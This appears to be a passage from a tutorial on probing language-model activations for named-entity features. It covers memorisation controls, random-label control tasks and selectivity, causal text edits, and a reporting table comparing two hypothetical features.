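Testing only on names absent from the training data prevents the probe from succeeding by memorisation. Without this restriction, the training and test sets can share many names. Lin and colleagues found that 58.4% of the mentions in their ACE 2005 test set also appeared in the training set. BERT's recall was 89.1% on these repeated mentions and 79.1% on the others. After they replaced each name with a fixed random string, recall was 76.3% and 46.7% respectively, so memorisation still worked fairly well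 even when the names had no regular form.

Holding out words is better than holding out whole names, because *Bank of Scotland* may be new to a probe that has already seen *Bank* and *of*. Even a strict split doesn't rule out a probe that only detects capital letters, since new names are capitalized too.

### Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task, the random-label test used in the first section to compare two probes on BERT. Because each word's label is random, a probe can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in training, which limits how high it can score.

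For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on random labels, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which lowered selectivity to 4.5 points because the larger probe could memorise far more. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and barely reduced it on the real ones. Dropout, a popular way to regularise such networks, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

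Most tokens in an entity signal are labeled 0, so the random labels should be 1 only as often as the real ones. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) does this by matching the real label's rate, so if 4 in 100 tokens have a property, each word has a 4% chance of being randomly labeled 1. The comparison should also use F1 rather than accuracy, because a probe that always predicts 0 is highly accurate on both the real and the random labels, which puts its selectivity near zero whatever the activations contain.

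Frequent words can still skew the share of tokens labeled 1. If *the* makes up 5% of the text and is randomly labeled 1, that share rises from about 10% to 14.5%. Averaging over several random draws reduces this problem.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language, since each word has one label regardless of context, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The score therefore depends on both the probe and how accessible word identity is in the activations. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for ranking models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses it, applying the same procedure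 to part-of-speech tags.

For entity features, the more serious limitation is that high selectivity rules out memorisation but is no evidence against a capital-letter feature. A probe that read only capital letters would have an F1 of 0.72 on the entity labels in the 10,000-token text. On random labels at a 10% rate, the best it could expect is about 0.18, by marking every token 1, so its selectivity would be high.

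### Intervening on the text

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) use controlled edits in a probing study. They changed the gender or number of one noun at a time in Spanish sentences from existing corpora. Making *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") feminine also requires changing the article and adjective, so a program followed the sentence's grammar and adjusted them to produce *la programadora talentosa*. A native speaker judged 73% of a sample of 100 edits correct.

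Probes that predicted the noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were more than 90% accurate on the original text. When the test set included the edited sentences, accuracy fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The probes had apparently learned which topics tend to go with masculine or feminine nouns. Probes on the noun's own vector lost much less accuracy.

The edits also allow a better estimate of how a property affects the activations. For entity status, the two estimates would be:

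naive = mean activation on names − mean activation on other words

paired = mean over words of (activation as a name − activation as an ordinary word)

Suppose a feature averages 8.0 on names and 0.5 on other words, a naive difference of 7.5. In pairs that use the same word, like *thanks Brown* and *less Brown Bread*, it averages 4.2 when the word is a name and 3.6 when it isn't, a paired difference of 0.6. Most of the naive difference therefore reflects which words tend to be names. Amini and colleagues calculated both differences for whole activation vectors and found that the paired estimates agreed closely across two corpora, while the naive ones varied more.

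A paired estimate is possible only for words that can take both values. Amini and colleagues left out nouns like *puente* ("bridge"), which is always masculine, and a study of entity status would have to leave out *Microsoft*. Its results would describe words like *Brown* and may not hold for names that have no other meaning.

Entity status is also harder to edit than gender because changing it means changing the context, and a feature might respond to the new words rather than the new status. Comparison edits that change the words but not the status, such as replacing *thanks Brown* with *praises Brown*, measure the response to new words. Only the part of a feature's response that exceeds this can be attributed to entity status.

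Text edits show what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations, as in the experiments at the end of the previous section. Amini and colleagues caution that such changes can remove other information along with the target, so the two kinds of intervention work best together.

### A reporting table

The last table applies these tests to two hypothetical features. The ordinary-text scores assume that each feature behaves the same way in the 10,000-token text as in the contrast set. Each of the 100 same-word pairs uses a different word, such as *Brown*, once as a name and once as an ordinary word, capitalized and mid-sentence both times. The invented names are new to both features.

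| Test | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, F1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary text, φ | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Capitalized names, mid-sentence | 46 of 50 active | 49 of 50 active |
| Capitalized names, sentence start | 46 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Lowercase names | 70 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Capitalized non-names, mid-sentence | 3 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Capitalized non-names, sentence start | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
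| Lowercase non-names | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Contrast set, φ | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Same-word pairs, active as a name | 81 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Same-word pairs, active as an ordinary word | 9 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Same-word pairs, φ | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Information added once word and case are known | 0.42 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Invented names, capitalized mid-sentence | 78 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

The information row measures how much the feature reduces uncertainty about entity status in the same-word pairs. In these pairs, knowing a token's word and case leaves even odds that it is part of an entity, which is one bit of uncertainty. Feature A removes 0.42 bits.

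Feature A passes because it separates lowercase names from lowercase non-names by a wide margin, even though it misses 30% of the lowercase names. Feature B fails because it responds to mid-sentence capitals. The two are nearly tied on ordinary text, and B looks better on invented names because that row contains no ordinary words for it to misclassify.
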